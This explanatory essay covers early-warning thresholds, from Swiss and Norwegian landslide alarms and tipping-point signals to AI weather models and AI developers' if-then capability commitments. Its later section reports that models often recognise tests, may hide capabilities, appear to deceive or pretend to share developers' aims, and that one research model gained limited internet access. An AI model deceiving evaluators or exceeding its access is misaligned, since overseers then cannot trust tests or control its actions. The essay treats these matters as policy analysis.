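At Preonzo in Switzerland, a tripwire worked much as its designers intended. People first noticed the rock slope above the village moving in 1989, and it began to accelerate in 2006. In 2010 the authorities installed a warning system with speed thresholds for an early alert, a public alarm and an evacuation. They based the thresholds on about ten years of measurements and on earlier collapses of similar slopes. In May 2012 they evacuated an industrial site and closed the roads a few days before 210,000 cubic metres of rock came down. *Forecasting the time of failure* (Petley, 2016) reports that nobody was hurt.

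Engineers can also try to predict the date of a collapse. The *inverse velocity method* plots one divided by the slope's speed. In many slopes, this value falls towards zero along a nearly straight line. Suppose a slope moved at 5 millimetres a day five days ago and moves at 10 today. The inverse has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, so it should reach zero, and the slope should collapse, in another five days. Petley reports that measurements up to the end of 2011 pointed only approximately to a collapse at Preonzo in 2012, and that even there the data were very noisy. *When is a rock slope going to fail?* attributes differences in forecast quality mainly to how often people measure the slope and how far the signal exceeds the noise.

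Speed thresholds did much worse at Veslemannen in Norway (Kristensen, Czekirda and colleagues, 2021, *Movements, failure and climatic control of the Veslemannen rockslide, Western Norway*). NVE, the national agency in charge, monitored the slope from October 2014 and evacuated the houses below each of the 16 times it raised the hazard level to red. The slope collapsed only after the last alarm, on 5 September 2019.

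The slope sped up after rain, usually within 2 to 12 hours, and then slowed down again. Its response to rain changed with the seasons. Kristensen and colleagues propose that a frozen surface layer kept water out in spring, so even rapid snowmelt had little effect. As the ground thawed, the same amount of rain moved the slope further, until the ground froze again around October. A high speed could therefore mean that the slope was about to collapse or that it was responding to September rain.

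The normal level also changed from year to year. The upper part moved about 0.8 metres a year until 2016, 1.9 metres in 2017 and 9 metres in 2018. NVE adjusted its thresholds at least annually, usually upwards, but the growing speeds still caused many evacuations in the last two years. Raising a threshold like this is risky because the alarm should detect an accelerating slope. NVE had no past collapse of this slope from which to judge what speed was dangerous.

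NVE does not count the 15 earlier alarms as false, because it had announced a high hazard, not a collapse. That is reasonable, because if the chance of a collapse during each alarm was 10%, most alarms would end without one and the evacuations could still be worthwhile. But the residents still had to leave home 16 times. Kristensen and colleagues credit the time NVE spent talking to residents, police and journalists for the continued acceptance of the alarms.

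Unlike the earlier accelerations, the final one began without rain, on 23 August. NVE raised the level to orange on 28 August and to red on 31 August. The railway below stayed open until the afternoon of 4 September, with NVE, the police and the train driver on the phone during each passage. That response took seconds, so it could rely on a much later signal than an evacuation could. The inverse velocity method also became useful at the end. One plot's estimate of the collapse time was off by 12 to 42 hours and another's by five hours, although Kristensen and colleagues chose the time intervals for both plots afterwards.

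They suggest that, with today's knowledge, building physical protection soon after discovering the danger might have been better. This resembles the advice from the dike study. At Veslemannen, no speed threshold could distinguish a wet autumn from an approaching collapse, and a barrier works without that distinction.

A better signpost might also have helped. *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning* (Lei and Sornette, 2026) uses the whole distribution of a slope's daily speeds instead of the latest speed. One measure, b, describes how quickly high speeds become rarer, with each tenfold increase in speed making such days about 10^b times rarer. At Veslemannen, b fell from about 2.25 in 2017 to 1.35 in 2019, so a tenfold increase made days about 180 times rarer in 2017 but only 22 times rarer in 2019. A second measure tests whether the highest speeds are too extreme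 even for that distribution. The red level requires such outliers at many points on the slope, so a burst of speed after rain is less likely to trigger it.

Lei and Sornette replayed the records from both slopes, using only the data available at each date. At Preonzo, their system would have turned red six days before the collapse. At Veslemannen, it would have turned red once, about three weeks before the collapse, and not at all during the autumn of 2018. One red alert is a large improvement on 16 evacuations, but residents would still have faced a long evacuation of about three weeks, and the system would have stood at orange for most of the nine months before. It is also easier to design a system that works on two slopes when the outcomes are already known.

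### Warning signs of a tipping point

Some systems change gradually until they reach a *tipping point*, then move quickly to a different state. A clear lake, for example, can turn murky and stay that way. A tripwire on the water's clarity would trip too late if clarity hardly changes before the tipping point. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that many such systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the tipping point, and that this slowing can serve as a general warning.

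A simple model shows what to look for. Let x be the system's distance from its normal state, and suppose that each day

x(tomorrow) = a · x(today) + a random disturbance.

A system that recovers quickly has a low a. As recovery slows, a approaches 1 and successive days become more alike. The variance of x also grows, because it is proportional to 1/(1 − a²). If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. An observer could watch for both changes without knowing what drives the system or where the tipping point lies, which would make them attractive warning signs.

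Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings raised two objections in 2012. The first is that researchers rarely state how often these signals are wrong, and that the error rates can be severe even under favourable assumptions. For example, in the simple model, if an observer compares 50 measurements from before a change with 50 from after it, a rise in a from 0.5 to 0.7 is only 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 500 measurements in each period, the same rise would be 4 standard errors, but the system may tip before anyone has collected that many.

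Boettiger and Hastings also object, in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, that researchers often test the signals on historical records of systems that did collapse. They simulated systems that could change state only by chance, without approaching a tipping point, and selected the runs in which this happened. The usual warning signs appeared in these runs more often than they should have. A signal that precedes most known collapses may therefore be a poor guide to whether an intact system will collapse.

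The objection doesn't refute the theory or apply to experiments with repeated trials, but it does apply in part to the landslide replays, since Lei and Sornette chose three slopes that had all collapsed. The quiet periods at Veslemannen give some evidence about false alarms, but a better test would include many slopes that moved for years and are still standing.

### When the signpost is itself a forecast

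Many alarms depend on a model's output. For instance, a city may order an evacuation when a weather model forecasts a hurricane above a certain strength. This alarm works only if the model can forecast storms that strong, and its training data may not include the strongest storms.

In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with the AI weather model FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without the strongest hurricanes, categories 3 to 5. Both forecast ordinary weather about equally well. But the second version could not accurately forecast category 5 storms from later years, and a city relying on it would have had no reason to doubt it until such a storm arrived.

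The model did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean. It then had some success with category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So it matters most whether the training data contain anything similar, even from another place. Newer models may behave differently, but their average accuracy won't show whether they do. A city can test its own model by withholding the strongest storms from the training data. It can also add a tripwire that is triggered by measured air pressure or wind and so doesn't depend on the model.

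### Capability thresholds for AI

Some AI developers use tripwires to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Holden Karnofsky calls these *if-then commitments*. The developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model's release or further development until they are ready. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and wrote the primer partly to promote it.

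The main example is a model that could guide someone without expertise through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model would have to ensure that determined users can't obtain this help. It would also have to protect the model's weights from theft, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

Karnofsky gives several reasons for committing in advance. People who disagree about when or whether such a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who expect it soon can also expect safeguards soon, while for sceptics the commitment requires little beyond the tests. Models without the capability don't need the safeguards. People who design tests can also use the commitment to decide what to look for, and regulators can later adopt the versions that prove practical.

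This argument is the same as the hospital's and depends on the same conditions. Tests have to reveal the capability before it does harm, but Karnofsky points out that a model may seem to lack a capability until someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it better tools. Recent models also often recognise tests, which makes this harder. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

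The primer's remedy is a buffer. Developers test the model on tasks easier than the dangerous one, such as answering questions about biology, and act when it does well on them. A model that fails the easier tasks is probably far from the threshold. But choosing the size of the buffer is harder here than in the doubling example. A score of 60% on a biology test doesn't show how many months remain before a model can guide someone through the whole task, and the next model may be much more capable than the last one tested.

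Preparing the response takes time too. Karnofsky suggests that a company estimate when its models will reach the threshold, and hire and build so that the safeguards are ready by that date. That estimate is a forecast, and if the models reach the threshold a year earlier than estimated, the company can keep its commitment only by stopping. Commercial pressure to break the commitment will be greatest at that point.

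Early harm may also be too severe to accept. A hospital can tolerate two days of extra errors, but an attack with a biological weapon could kill many people before anyone traced it to a model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall them. For this kind of danger, the tripwire has to be a test result obtained before release, because the first real incident would come too late.

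Karnofsky acknowledges other limits. The science of testing is young, and today's thresholds may soon look badly chosen. The most important risks may be ones that nobody has listed. The method works poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single threshold captures them. Karnofsky also expects regulation to be necessary, because voluntary promises are unlikely to hold against large commercial opportunities.

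Companies that keep their commitments may also fall behind those that make none, so the primer allows an escape clause that releases a developer when a rival without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. The clause is understandable, but it weakens the tripwire because the response then depends on competitors' behaviour as well as on the measured capability. A developer in a close race also has a motive to judge that the clause applies.

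Some of the commitments were already firmer than others when Karnofsky wrote. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI's framework barred the release of models above one risk level and further development above a higher one. Google DeepMind listed its critical capabilities and possible safeguards but had not yet specified which safeguards went with which capability. Its plan was an incomplete tripwire, as defined here, because the company would choose its response only after a model reached a critical capability.

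Critics object that AI has already passed thresholds that would once have seemed obvious reasons to stop. They argue that an if-then commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause once models appeared to deceive or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The critics want developers to act as though they had made that commitment.

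No company had promised this in 2020, so the argument doesn't show that anyone broke a written commitment, and it is debatable whether the behaviour in question would have met the threshold. But people do get used to each new capability as it arrives, and a threshold that seemed alarming in advance can look ordinary once a model has crossed it. NVE also raised its thresholds as the slope at Veslemannen sped up. It had some reason to, since the slope had survived the earlier speeds, but the slope eventually collapsed. A developer that revises a threshold should therefore explain what it has learned since setting it, preferably before a model comes close.

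By late 2026 developers had added controls that don't depend on a capability score. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also requires safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a model is safe enough. A tripwire lets work continue until a test shows danger, but a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show safety for work to continue. The decision is then less likely to rest on a test that missed a capability, though someone still has to judge the argument.

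OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI's pause followed a signal, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

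A delay without an alarm is like building the dam higher from the start. It avoids the risk that a test will miss the danger, and it gives people time to prepare before they need the safeguards. But it holds up work whether or not the danger is real, and without a threshold it's harder for outsiders to tell when the delay should end. Its effect also depends largely on which work stops. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.
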